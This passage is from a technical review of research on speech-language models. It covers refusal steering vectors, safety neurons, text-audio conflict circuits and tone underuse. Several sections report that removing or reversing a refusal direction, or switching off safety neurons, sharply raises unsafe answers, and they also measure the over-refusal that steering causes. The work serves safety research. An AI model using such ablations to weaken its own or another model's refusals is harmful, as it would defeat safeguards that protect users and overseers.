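| Model | No steering | Harmless minus harmful speech | Refused minus answered speech | SARSteer |
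|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6 | 84.0 | 90.8 | 10.8 |
| Kimi-Audio | 15.6 | 72.4 | 30.7 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.0 | 58.8 | 52.3 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.2 | 62.8 | 15.2 | 5.2 |
| Voxtral Mini | 34.0 | 50.8 | 26.8 | 30.0 |

*Percentage of harmful spoken requests that the model answered, according to an AI judge.*

SARSteer made a large difference to Qwen2-Audio but a modest one to the three models in the lower rows. In Voxtral Mini, one of the speech vectors did slightly better than SARSteer. People who checked 500 of the judge's labels agreed with 91 per cent. In 43 of the 46 errors, the judge had labelled a safe reply as unsafe, so the true rates of unsafe replies are probably a little lower.

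### Protecting harmless requests

Adding a refusal vector to every reply risks making the model refuse harmless requests too. To limit this, Lin and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the activations for harmless recordings. This technique finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. They kept the top ten and removed them from the steering vector:

v⊥ = v − UUᵀv

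The columns of U are the ten directions, and UUᵀv is the part of v that lies among them.

SARSteer still adds v⊥ to every request, harmful or not. Removing the ten directions protects a harmless request only if the model's decision about it depends on those directions and hardly at all on the others. Lin and colleagues assume this because activations for harmless requests lie mostly along the removed directions, but changing an activation along other directions could still affect the output.

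In their own tests, the step reduced over-refusal with little loss of safety, and the three newer models refused at most 1.6 per cent of harmless requests with SARSteer on. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) reimplemented the method in *SafeNexus* and got less favourable results. Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals of harmless prompts rose from 41.3 to 59.3 per cent. VITA-1.5's rose only from 20.0 to 21.3 per cent, but SARSteer barely improved that model's safety on one of two speech benchmarks.

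The choice of harmless requests probably explains much of this disagreement. Asking for an official bank statement is plainly legitimate, and Lin and colleagues drew many of their test questions from the same collection as the recordings they used to find the ten directions. Yu and colleagues instead used prompts with misleading signs of danger. The protective step may not work for requests that only sound dangerous.

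### One refusal direction for several kinds of input

*Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that speech and text share a refusal direction. The researchers expressed 520 harmful written requests in 11 formats, using text, synthetic speech, images and video, alone and in combination. In the combined formats, they split each request between the parts. For example, they might pair a typed question about how to make the object named in a recording with a recording that names a weapon.

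For seven of the formats, Wang, Li and colleagues computed a separate refusal vector in Qwen2.5-Omni, using the same harmful-minus-harmless difference as Foo and Lee. The vectors for speech and text had almost the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.974, compared with only 0.76 in Foo and Lee's test of the same model. Foo and Lee had matched each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject. Wang, Li and colleagues collected their 500 harmless requests separately, so their vectors may also reflect differences in subject and phrasing between the harmful and harmless requests. Those differences would be the same in speech and in text.

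The researchers then measured how far each request fell along the text direction, on a scale where 0 is the average harmless typed request and 1 is the average harmful one. Harmful requests in a single format stayed above 0.9 after layer 16. Those split between text and speech reached about 0.95 at layer 12, then fell sharply and recovered only to about 0.7. The model also replied safely to fewer of the split requests, 83.7 per cent compared with about 97 per cent for those in a single format.

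Wang, Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to a weaker signal along the refusal direction. But a split request is also harder to understand. If the model had not fully connected the typed question with the spoken word, the signal would be weak for that reason alone. Giving the model the whole request in both the recording and the typed text would help separate the effect of mixing formats from the effect of splitting the request.

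Their steering experiment is more direct. They added the vector computed from typed requests at layers 15 to 17 while the model processed requests split between text and speech. At the lowest strength, the share of safe replies to harmful requests rose from 83.7 to 95.8 per cent, while the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell only from 98.3 to 97.0 per cent. At five times that strength, nearly every reply to a harmful request was safe, but the model answered only 41.6 per cent of harmless requests. A vector computed from text can evidently produce refusals when the dangerous part of a request is spoken.

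The researchers also combined the vectors for different formats into one shared direction. At the lowest strength, 97.7 per cent of replies were safe and the model answered 96.4 per cent of harmless requests, close to the result for the text vector. Their defence, OmniSteer, adds this direction in a few layers, and a small trained network sets its strength for each input. OmniSteer raised the average share of safe replies across eight datasets and three models from 69.9 to 91.2 per cent. The results for speech alone are more mixed.

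| Model | Safe replies, HarmBench | Safe replies, BeaverTails | Harmless requests answered, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 83.5 → 97.5 | 81.7 → 96.7 | 86.0 → 76.0 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 79.3 → 81.7 | 94.7 → 93.2 | 78.8 → 77.9 |
| MiniCPM-o | 76.3 → 93.5 | 89.1 → 87.5 | 73.9 → 75.1 |

*Percentages before and after OmniSteer, on spoken versions of two collections of written requests.*

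Only Qwen2.5-Omni improved clearly on both collections, and it also began to refuse more harmless requests. The small networks had learned from spoken examples as well as text, images and video, so these gains are little evidence of whether features learned from text alone work on speech.

### Correcting for the type of input

A direction learned from text can transfer to a new type of input and still be badly calibrated for it. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, found this problem with images and video. They did not test audio, but speech may well have the same problem.

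Researchers computed a refusal direction from typed requests, then strengthened it while five models described safe and unsafe images. This made Molmo2 refuse 97.1 per cent of the unsafe images and 99.2 per cent of the safe ones. Image activations tended to lie on the refusal side of the direction whatever the images showed.

To correct this, the researchers averaged the activations for a set of randomly coloured images, which have no meaningful content. They subtracted this average from each activation before measuring how far it fell along the refusal direction, and steered only if the result was on the refusal side. Molmo2 then refused 68.1 per cent of unsafe images and 7.3 per cent of safe ones. Without steering, it had refused almost none of either. The corrected method also raised refusals of harmful video, from 28.8 to 88.2 per cent for Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7 to 11.9 per cent for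 InternVL 3.5.

Audio might also shift activations the other way, away from refusal. Savoldi and colleagues found that attaching silence or background noise to a typed request made most open models less safe. If the mere presence of audio causes this shift, an alarm threshold set on typed requests would miss some spoken ones. An auditor could check by measuring where silent and harmless recordings fall along the direction learned from text. If they all shift by a similar amount, subtracting that amount may be enough to correct the problem.

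### Safety neurons for speech and for every input

Yu and colleagues looked for shared safety features in individual neurons. They scored each neuron in the feed-forward components by how much it typically adds to the residual stream:

S(n) = ‖ā(n) · w(n)‖

Here ā(n) is the neuron's average activation over a set of requests, and w(n) is the vector through which it affects the residual stream. In each layer, they took the top 3 per cent of neurons for harmful requests and dropped any that were also in the top 3 per cent for ordinary requests. They did this separately for text, text with images, and text with speech, and called the neurons on all three lists universal safety neurons.

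The neurons on the speech list matter for safety when a request combines text and speech. Switching them off raised the rate of unsafe answers to such requests from 23.2 to 49.0 per cent in Qwen2.5-Omni, and from 22.0 to 52.6 per cent in VITA-1.5. Switching off the same number of random neurons changed these rates by about one percentage point.

Switching off the universal neurons raised unsafe answers, averaged over all combinations of inputs, from 29.1 to 45.2 per cent in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 27.7 to 46.5 per cent in VITA-1.5. General ability barely changed. A second experiment, with separate results for speech, tripled the neurons' activations. This lowered unsafe answers to text-and-speech requests from 23.2 to 8.0 per cent in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 60.2 to 8.2 per cent in MiniCPM-o.

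The overlap between the lists is less convincing than these effects. To find the neurons, Yu and colleagues added a written warning to every harmful request, but not to the ordinary ones, stating that the request was unsafe and telling the model to refuse. Neurons that respond to the warning could therefore appear on all three lists even if the model detected spoken and written danger in different ways. The researchers reasonably explain that jailbreaks may not trigger the model's safety response without such a prompt, but adding it makes the search more likely to find neurons involved in following a written instruction to refuse. SARSteer has a similar limitation, since its vector also comes from a written refusal.

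A better test of whether speech and text share neurons would be to identify one list of neurons from typed requests and another from spoken requests, without the warning, then switch off the neurons on each list while the model processes the other kind of request. If switching off the text list affected spoken requests as much as switching off the speech list did, the evidence for shared neurons would be much stronger.

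### Why the speech vectors seemed to fail

Lin and colleagues blame the failure of their speech vectors on how the activations are arranged. In text, harmful and harmless requests overlap in the early layers and separate later, whereas in speech they are separate in every layer. The researchers also compared the two groups using centred kernel alignment, which measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the pattern of similarities within one set of activations matches the pattern within another. The score was 0.67 in text and 0.06 in speech. They argue that there is therefore no valid path from one group to the other in speech.

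But subtracting one average from another doesn't require the groups to overlap. Foo and Lee's speech direction separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, and removing it at layer 16 of Qwen2.5-Omni greatly reduced the refusal margin.

The sign of the harmless-minus-harmful vector is a simpler explanation for its effect. Researchers usually compute a refusal direction as harmful minus harmless, so that adding it increases refusal. Adding the reverse should make a harmful request's activations more like those of a harmless one, and so reduce refusal. Consistent with this, the published scores for Qwen2.5-Omni imply that its refusals of harmful requests fell from 43.6 to 1.6 per cent. Such a large effect in a consistent direction is unlikely to come from noise, which is how Lin and colleagues describe their speech vectors.

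| | Foo and Lee | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5-Omni and four others | Qwen2.5-Omni and four others in the speech-vector comparison |
| Speech direction | Harmful minus harmless | Harmless minus harmful |
| Operation | Remove it at one layer | Add it in every layer |
| Positions | Whole sequence | Tokens of the reply |
| Measure | Refusal margin at the first token | Full replies |
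| Effect | Less tendency to refuse | More harmful answers |

Read this way, the two results agree. Both operations move activations away from the harmful side, and both weaken refusal.

The refused-minus-answered vector had the right sign to increase refusal, yet adding it made harmful answers more common in four of the five models. The averages may have been unreliable for Qwen3-Omni, which refused about 92 per cent of the harmful test requests. If it refused the fitting recordings at a similar rate, only about eight of them went into the "answered" average. But Qwen2-Audio refused 62 per cent, which should have left enough recordings in both groups, and its result was the worst. Other possible explanations are that the refused and answered requests differed in subject or phrasing, or that the vector behaves differently when added throughout a reply.

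In a version of Qwen2-Audio without instruction training, both speech vectors reduced the rate of harmful answers from 62.8 to about 46 per cent, which fits poorly with the explanation based on sign. However, that model refused harmful and harmless requests about equally often, with or without the vectors, so the reduction may have come from poor or irrelevant replies rather than better refusals.

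### An experiment to settle the dispute

Foo and Lee showed that the refusal margin depends on a speech direction, but they did not test whether adding that direction could produce refusals. The Omni-Safety measurements suggest that it could. The speech vector is nearly the same length as the text vector and has a cosine similarity of 0.974 with it, so it consists of about 98 per cent of the text vector plus a perpendicular part about 23 per cent as long. Since adding the text vector worked, adding the speech vector probably would too. Wang, Li and colleagues reported steering with the text vector and with combinations of vectors, but not with the speech vector alone.

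Qwen2.5-Omni is the obvious model for a direct test because all these speech studies used it. Researchers could compute harmful-minus-harmless vectors from spoken requests and from the same requests in writing. They could scale the vectors to equal length, then add and subtract them at the same layers and positions, with random vectors as a control. They would judge the model's full replies to new spoken requests, including harmless ones that contain alarming words.

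If adding the speech vector increased refusal of harmful requests and subtracting it reduced refusal, the sign would explain why the harmless-minus-harmful vector failed. If only the text vector could increase refusal, Lin and colleagues would be right that speech is a poor source of steering vectors. Testing the refused-minus-answered vector too would show whether it fails even under these conditions.

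Repeating the test with human recordings would show whether the result depends on synthetic voices, but it would still cover only danger expressed in words. To cover risks such as a child asking about a power drill, an auditor would need matched recordings of children and adults, and a test of whether the difference between them affects the reply.

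## How a model settles a conflict between text and audio

A speech-text model often receives written context along with a recording, and the two can disagree, as when a user corrects a mistake aloud but the chat history still contains it. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (Billa, 2026) paired recordings with transcripts in which one detail was wrong. The prompt warned that the transcript might be incorrect and told the models to answer from what they heard. Qwen2-Audio still followed the transcript 63.2 per cent of the time and Ultravox 48.8 per cent. Two older commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, did so 23.2 and 16.6 per cent of the time. When Billa replaced the recording with a written version, the rate fell to 0.9 per cent for GPT-4o and 1.6 per cent for Gemini, so both can follow the instruction when both sources are text.

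Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, searched for the circuits behind the preference for text in Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox. They conclude that the text circuit actively suppresses information from the recording. But a simpler explanation, that both sources influence the answer and the text usually has more influence, fits their results about as well.

### Speech says "open", text says "closed"

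In one test item, a synthetic voice says that open stations are shown in normal font, but the transcript has "closed" instead of "open". The model is asked which type is shown in normal font and can answer only A or B. In other items, the audio and transcript differ in a number, a length of time or a negation.

The prompt does not specify which source to trust, so following the text is a preference rather than an error. In Qwen2-Audio, that preference depends on input order. The model followed the text about 70 per cent of the time when the transcript came after the recording, but 47 to 50 per cent when the transcript came first. Ultravox followed the text 56 to 66 per cent of the time in either order.

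### Scoring components along a path

Cho and colleagues looked for a text circuit and an audio circuit separately, using prompts that contained only text or only audio. They scored attention heads and individual feed-forward neurons.

To find the text circuit, they ran the model on a transcript that said "closed" and on a counterfactual one that said "open". They measured F, the logit of the answer "closed" minus that of "open". They then estimated each component's effect on F with a form of attribution patching.

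Ordinary attribution patching uses the gradient at a single point. The estimate can be badly wrong if F does not change in a straight line between the two inputs. In a comparison with real patching, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that such estimates accounted for only 27 per cent of the variation in the true effects. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced a version that averages the gradient along a path from one input to the other. Cho and colleagues used five points on the path:

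S(v) = (a_clean − a_cf) · (1/5) Σ_k ∇F(e_k)

e_k = e_cf + (k/5)(e_clean − e_cf)

Here a_clean and a_cf are the activations of component v for the "closed" and "open" inputs. The e terms are the vectors that enter the backbone, and e_k is a blend of the vectors for the two inputs, with k running from 1 to 5. ∇F(e_k) is the gradient of F with respect to v's activation, evaluated at that blend.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 for "closed" and 0.5 for "open", and the five gradients are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Their average is 0.3, so the neuron scores 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. The gradient at the "closed" end alone would give only 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.30, because it leaves out the larger gradients in the middle of the path.

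### Keeping the circuit and replacing the rest

The components with the largest scores, positive or negative, form a candidate circuit. Because the scores are only estimates, the researchers then have to test whether the circuit really produces the behaviour. They run the model on the "closed" input but give every component outside the circuit the activation it had for "open". Faithfulness is the share of the original difference that survives:

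faithfulness = (F_circuit − F_cf) / (F_clean − F_cf)

If F is 3 for "closed", −3 for "open" and 1.8 when only the circuit has its "closed" activations, faithfulness is 4.8 / 6 = 0.8.

Cho and colleagues chose the smallest circuits that scored above 0.8 on prompts they had not used for the search. These contained 20 per cent of the components in Qwen2-Audio and 10 per cent in Ultravox. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025), whose method they adapted, is a study of vision-language models in which the circuits needed an average of 7 per cent of the components for text tasks and 15 per cent for the same tasks with images. At equal sizes, the audio circuits were generally less faithful than the text circuits, which suggests that the models spread audio processing over more components.

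### Where the two circuits overlap

The researchers compared the text and audio circuits by dividing the number of components the two circuits share by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits with 100 components each, 60 of them shared, would score 60 / 140, or about 0.43. The researchers then rescaled the score so that random circuits get 0 and identical ones get 1.

| Position in the prompt | Qwen2-Audio | Ultravox |
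|---|---|---|
| Recording or transcript | about 0.01 | above 0.40 |
| Question | 0.54 to 0.68 (both models) | |
| Last token before the answer | 0.66 to 0.89 (both models) | |

The two circuits also work similarly where they overlap most. When Cho and colleagues swapped the parts of the circuits that act on the question, or on the last token, faithfulness stayed close to its original level. Swapping the parts that act on the recording and the transcript reduced faithfulness almost to the level of random components, even though these parts overlap considerably in Ultravox. The Ultravox result illustrates Hanna and colleagues' earlier warning that measuring overlap can't replace measuring faithfulness.

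The models seem to process the recording and the transcript differently at first, then use many of the same components to answer. Activations for the recording also become more similar to those for the transcript in the late layers.

### Suppression or competition

The main evidence for suppression comes from ablating the circuits when speech and text conflict. Cho and colleagues ablated the text circuit by replacing its activations at the transcript's positions with their averages. They did the same to the audio circuit at the recording's positions, and then ablated both circuits together.

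| Model and detail changed | No ablation | Without text circuit | Without audio circuit | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, adjective | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2-Audio, negation | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2-Audio, number | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2-Audio, time | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Ultravox, adjective | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| Ultravox, negation | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
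| Ultravox, number | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Ultravox, time | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

*Share of answers that match the recording.*

The rise from 0.33 to 0.82 shows that the text circuit strongly influences the answer, but not that the text suppresses the audio. The model has only two permitted answers, so removing support for one favors the other. Suppose the recording adds 2 points to "open" and the transcript adds 3 to "closed", so the model answers "closed". Without the transcript's 3 points, it answers "open", even though the recording still contributes 2. Suppression would mean that the transcript lowers the recording's contribution, say from 2 to 1.

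The other ablations also fit simple competition. Removing the audio circuit usually makes the model follow the text even more, so the recording was still affecting the answer. The exception is negation in Qwen2-Audio, where removing the audio circuit increases the number of answers that match the recording by about 12 out of 248, which could be chance. Removing both circuits leaves Qwen2-Audio near 0.5, as expected if little evidence remains on either side.

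If the text suppressed the audio, removing the audio circuit should have a larger effect once the text circuit is gone. In the first row, removing the audio circuit lowers the share by 20 points with the text circuit in place and by 37 points without it. But the starting shares are 0.33 and 0.82, so the first has less room to fall. Log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), largely correct for this. On that scale, the audio circuit's effect is 1.2 with the text circuit and 1.7 without it. The effect is larger without the text circuit in six of the seven rows that can be converted (a share of 0.00 has no finite log-odds), but mostly by a small amount, and it is smaller in the seventh. These results are consistent with some suppression, but with only 250 to 370 items per row, they are weak evidence for it.

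A transcript that comes after the recording cannot change the activations at the recording's positions, because attention reaches only backwards. This is the order in which Qwen2-Audio tends to answer from the text, so any suppression of the audio must happen later, at the question or the last token. The transcript may simply take up attention that would otherwise go to the recording, since each head's attention weights sum to 1.

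*Beyond Text Following* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that differed only in whether they included the conflicting text. On English items from Billa's benchmark, five models followed the recording 34.4 per cent of the time with the text and 96.5 per cent without it. The models had clearly understood the speech, but competition between the text and the audio would produce the same result.

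Their probes show more directly that the text does not erase the audio information from the model. When Qwen2-Audio had to identify sounds such as coughs and sighs, a probe could read the correct sound from late-layer activations 91 per cent of the time, even though the prompt included a false description. A probe trained on prompts without the description scored only 8.7 per cent on prompts with it, so the description changed how the model represented the answer.

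Gao and colleagues also copied activations from the run without the conflicting text into the run with it. Copying the activation at the last position restored the right answer in 81 per cent of the cases they tested, while copying the activations at the recording's positions never did. In their example prompt, the recording comes before the conflicting text, so its activations are the same in both runs and copying them changes nothing. This result therefore does not show that the recording's positions are unimportant.

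### Copying late activations into early layers

Cho and colleagues also tried to strengthen the audio by back-patching, which copies activations from a late layer into an earlier one. They ran the model once and saved the activations at the recording's positions, often from layer 31, the last in these models. They then ran it again and inserted them near the start, often between layers 0 and 3 in Qwen2-Audio. The later layers could then process a version of the recording that was already closer to text.

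Nikankin and colleagues had used the same technique on images, where it closed about a third of the accuracy gap between image and text tasks. The gains for audio varied widely.

| Test | Qwen2-Audio | Ultravox |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic speech, eight languages | 0.30 → 0.46 | 0.41 → 0.48 |
| Synthetic speech, English only | 0.30 → 0.40 | 0.44 → 0.47 |
| Natural speech, eight languages | 0.28 → 0.41 | 0.44 → 0.46 |
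| Synthetic speech, same two layers throughout | 0.31 → 0.37 | not reported |

*Share of answers that match the recording, before and after back-patching.*

The first three rows use the layers that worked best for each language and type of conflict on a small separate sample. With the same pair of layers in every case, the average gain in Qwen2-Audio fell from 0.16 to 0.06, and English got worse by 0.04.

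*Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* reports an unsuccessful replication with Qwen2-Audio. The researchers rebuilt 300 English items with a different synthetic voice and used the published layers. The share of answers that matched the recording went from 0.207 to 0.213, as 14 answers began to match and 12 stopped matching. They compare this with the published gain of 0.16, but that figure averages eight languages. The published English gain of 0.10 is a fairer comparison, and it is still well above the 0.04 upper limit of their confidence interval. They attribute the failure to sensitivity to the exact configuration, which seems plausible given how much the original gains depended on the choice of layers.

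Even when back-patching works, it does not distinguish suppression from competition. It increased the average length of Qwen2-Audio's activation vectors for the recording by nearly half, and the model attended more to the audio. Under either explanation, a stronger audio signal would make the model follow the audio more often. A model that guessed would also score the target of 0.5, so an intervention that made its answers more random could look like an improvement. Cho and colleagues checked for general damage and found almost no change when speech and text agreed. Back-patching a different recording would show whether the gain depends on what the speaker said.

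### Where audio enters and which heads read it

Chen and colleagues used causal tracing on prompts without any conflict and found that audio reaches the text late in Qwen models and has its largest effect at the last token. A typical prompt asked for the speaker's gender, listed "male, female" as options, and ended with "The speaker's gender is". When the researchers restored one text position at a time, the words naming the options also had a clear effect in the middle layers for some tasks. This happened with animal sounds in the Qwen models and with the speaker's language in DeSTA and Voxtral. Chen and colleagues suggest that reading an option prompts the model to search the recording for matching information. If so, a conflict test that names both answers may make the audio easier to use than an open question would.

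Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya (2026), in *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?*, looked for the attention heads involved. For each of the 1,024 heads in Qwen2-Audio, they measured how much of the last token's attention went to the recording and correlated that amount with whether the model answered correctly. They call the 20 heads with the strongest correlations "audio specialists". These heads lie between layers 14 and 26, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that audio enters late.

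They then computed the difference between activations for a recording and for silence, averaged it over the layers containing these heads, and added a multiple of it to the model's final activation. Accuracy on 1,000 questions about speech, sounds and music rose from 49.20 to 57.25 per cent. When they used random heads to choose the layers, accuracy rose by only 2.2 points. A more direct intervention on the outputs of the specialist heads raised accuracy to 54.30 per cent, while the same intervention on random heads had almost no effect.

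The heads evidently help to locate useful audio information, but "specialist" may be too strong. The selection also counts negative correlations, so some of the heads may attend more to the recording when the model is wrong. In *Inherited Heads*, Das (2026) also found that the list of important heads can depend heavily on how researchers rank them. One ranking used the amount of attention a head gave to the relevant part of a recording, and the other used the share of the head's audio attention that went there. The two rankings shared 69 of their top 100 heads in Qwen2-Audio but only 4 in Ultravox.

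Das's main experiment supports the idea that speech and text share internal components. Six people spoke in turn, and the model had to describe what one of them talked about. Das chose 100 attention heads by running a written version of the task on a text-only relative of Qwen2-Audio. Forcing the same heads in Qwen2-Audio to attend to a chosen speaker made the model describe that speaker's topic 95.0 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for 100 random heads. In Ultravox the figures were 85.0 and 45.0 per cent.

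In Ultravox, five random control sets of 29 heads produced success rates from 0.8 to 65.0 per cent, so a comparison with only one random set could support either conclusion. Random sets varied much less in Qwen2-Audio, so this is less of a concern for the results from Glazer and colleagues.

### What an auditor can use

When a model follows a wrong transcript, an auditor should first give it the same recording without the transcript. If the model now answers correctly, it had understood the speech but followed the text, and if it is still wrong, it probably misheard. Gao and colleagues found that removing the text restored only 48.9 per cent of answers about a speaker's emotion, so poor perception explains many of those failures.

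This test and some of the repairs work without access to the model's activations. Billa told Gemini 2.0 Flash that the transcript had been deliberately corrupted, which cut text-following from 19.0 to 3.8 per cent in English and Japanese. Asking the model to transcribe the recording before answering raised text-following to 33 per cent. When a model's answers with and without the text differed, Gao and colleagues blended the two sets of scores. Across nine combinations of model and task, this made the models follow the recording 45.8 percentage points more often and lowered accuracy by 2.1 points when the text was right.

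Internal evidence is more useful for tracing how the text reaches the answer. Gao and colleagues found that patching the positions of the conflicting text changed every answer at layer 0 and none at layer 16. Patching the last position changed 7.1 per cent of answers at layer 16 and all of them at layer 29. The information probably passed through the question's tokens in between. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* supports this, since blocking attention from the last position to a false written claim had almost no effect. An auditor who tested only that direct connection might wrongly conclude that the claim did not matter.

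None of these experiments tested refusal. A similar preference for text could be dangerous if a user says "don't delete the files" and a faulty transcript omits "don't", but the auditor would have to test such requests separately.

The circuits are also far from an algorithm that a person could read. The circuit that completes "Dursley" has two attention heads whose functions are known, while the one in Qwen2-Audio contains a fifth of all components in a model with 1,024 heads and thousands of neurons per layer. The scores show which components matter but not what each one computes, and a different set of components might pass the same test.

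The faithfulness scores come from prompts with only speech or only text, so they do not show that the circuits explain how the model settles a conflict. Ultravox still tended to favour the text after Cho and colleagues ablated both circuits, so other components contribute to the preference. A readable account would identify the heads that copy "closed" from the transcript to the question and show how the model weighs it against "open" at the last token. It would also explain why Qwen2-Audio stops preferring the text when the transcript comes first.

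## Tone of voice that a model represents but does not use

"You remembered the lilies" is a statement if the speaker's voice falls at the end and a question if it rises. Prosody is the pattern of pitch, timing and loudness that carries meaning beyond the words. It also conveys emotion, so an assistant that ignores it may treat a frightened caller like a calm one.

*Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) distinguishes three ways a model can get the tone wrong. In a perception failure, the audio encoder or interface loses the difference between two tones before it reaches the text backbone. In an interpretation failure, the difference reaches the backbone, but the backbone represents the wrong category, such as "statement" for a question. In an underuse failure, the backbone represents the right category, but the answer doesn't fully reflect it. A better encoder could fix a perception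 failure but would do little for an underuse failure.

### Same words, different tone

Peng and Nuchged tested Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4-Multimodal, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5 on three collections of human recordings in which the same speakers say the same or nearly the same words in different tones. IViE has 430 recordings of 72 speakers of six UK dialects reading short sentences as questions or statements. CREMA-D and VESUS have 4,348 and 10,073 recordings, respectively, of actors sounding happy, sad, angry or neutral. DeSTA2.5's training data included CREMA-D, so the researchers left out that pairing and tested the other eleven combinations of model and collection.

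The matching is flawed in one of IViE's three sentence pairs, where the statement is "We live in Ealing" but the question is "You live in Ealing?" A classifier that recognised only the pronoun would get that third of the recordings right and half of the rest by chance, for an accuracy of 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 67 per cent.

### Following tone to the last layers

The researchers first trained linear probes on the encoder and on the audio interface's output, and tested them on new speakers. They also trained probes on encoders with random weights, to measure how well a probe does when the encoder has learned nothing.

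| Model | Question or statement | Emotion, CREMA-D | Emotion, VESUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 81 (55) | 88 (60) | 71 (42) |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 71 (52) | 92 (57) | 69 (38) |
| DeSTA2.5 | 76 (51) | left out | 72 (40) |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 79 (58) | 54 (60) | 42 (43) |

*Probe accuracy at the audio interface in per cent, with the random-weight result in brackets. Guessing gives 50 for questions and 25 for emotions.*

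Phi-4 is the exception on emotion. A probe halfway through its encoder identifies the emotions in CREMA-D with 84 per cent accuracy, but accuracy at the interface is below the random-weight result. Peng and Nuchged call this a perception failure. However, a linear probe on a late backbone layer extracted 0.93 of the 2 bits needed to identify one of four emotions. The backbone can only get this information from the interface, so the interface must pass on some of it in a form that the interface probe missed, perhaps because that probe averages over the whole recording. The evidence that Phi-4 loses emotional information is stronger on VESUS, where probe accuracy did not exceed 52 per cent at any encoder layer.

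The second test used the logit lens at the last position before the answer. At each layer, the researchers compared the scores of words such as "question" and "asking" with those of words such as "statement", and did the same for emotions. They counted a tone as decodable if the AUROC at the best layer was at least 0.75. Eight of the eleven combinations passed, with values from 0.81 to 1.00, all in late layers. The three that failed were Phi-4 on both emotion collections (0.61 and 0.56) and Qwen2.5-Omni on VESUS (0.63).

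Qwen2.5-Omni's value near 0.5 means that the lens showed no clear category. A model that misread the tone would consistently favour a wrong category. The study therefore provides little evidence that any model misread the tone, although Peng and Nuchged class the Qwen2.5-Omni result as a partial interpretation failure.

The results for questions are less certain than those for emotions. A model that leaned towards "question" for "You live" and "statement" for "We live" would reach an AUROC of 0.78 from the pronoun alone. Three of the models scored only slightly higher, between 0.81 and 0.83. DeSTA2.5's late activations separated questions from statements perfectly, although the probe at its interface was only 76 per cent accurate. DeSTA2.5 normally receives a transcript, and a question mark in it may have identified the questions.

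### How much of the tone reaches the answer

To measure use, the researchers asked each model to name the tone under three conditions. It received the recording, or a bare transcript, or a transcript that named the tone, such as one introduced by "The speaker says (with anger)". They then calculated how far the recording moved the model from the bare result towards the named one:

share recovered = (recording − bare transcript) / (named tone − bare transcript)

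On an additional collection of acted emotions, Audio Flamingo 3 scored 20.7 per cent with the transcript alone, 68.0 per cent with the recording and 99.1 per cent with the tone named. The recording therefore raised the score by 47.3 points, which is 60 per cent of the 78.4-point gain from naming the tone.

| Model | Question or statement | Emotion, CREMA-D | Emotion, VESUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36, underused | 48, underused | 24, weak signal |
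| Audio Flamingo 3 | 30, underused | 92, used | 43, underused |
| DeSTA2.5 | 0, underused | left out | 59, underused |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 31, underused | 23, not perceived | 16, not perceived |

*Share recovered in per cent, with the researchers' diagnosis.*

Seven of the eleven combinations count as underuse. DeSTA2.5 is the extreme case, since it answered "statement" for every recording in IViE.

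These shares probably overstate the problem. When the prompt names the tone, the model only has to read it, and acted emotions are ambiguous enough that no listener would match that score. A fairer standard is how much a probe can extract from the same recordings. On VESUS, Audio Flamingo 3 named 57 per cent of emotions correctly, and the probe at its interface identified 69 per cent. That 12-point gap is much smaller than the 57 per cent of the range that the model supposedly leaves unused. However, a probe on a late layer extracted 1.55 of 2 bits, so the true gap may be wider.

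A model may also underuse tone because it has a constant preference for one answer. AUROC measures only ranking, so a model can have a perfect AUROC while giving the same answer to every recording. Suppose the score for "question" minus the score for "statement" is −1 and −2 for two questions, and −4 and −5 for two statements. The AUROC is 1, but every difference is negative, so the model always answers "statement". Tone affects this model's scores, but a constant preference for "statement" outweighs it, much as a written transcript can outweigh a recording without suppressing it.

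### Edits that push every answer one way

Peng and Nuchged then tested whether the late activations affect the answer. They split the emotions into two contrasts, happy against sad and neutral against angry, which gave 18 combinations of model and contrast. For each one, they steered the model at the last position with the difference between the two tones' average activations:

h ← h + α(μ₊ − μ₋)

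μ₊ is the average for the target tone, such as angry, and α sets the strength of the edit. The edit moved the scores towards the target tone in all 18 combinations. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the share of angry CREMA-D recordings that the model called angry rose from 37 per cent with no edit to 76 per cent at α = 1 and 100 per cent at α = 2. At that strength, the added vector is about 37 per cent as long as a typical activation. The corresponding share reached 100 per cent in 15 of the 18 combinations by α = 8.

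In activation patching, the researchers replaced the last position's activation with one from a recording of the opposite tone, and the scores moved in the expected direction in all 36 comparisons. A shift towards the other recording's answer is unsurprising so close to the output, but it shows that tone has some influence on the answer in the unedited model. This fits a constant preference better than a signal that the model does not use.

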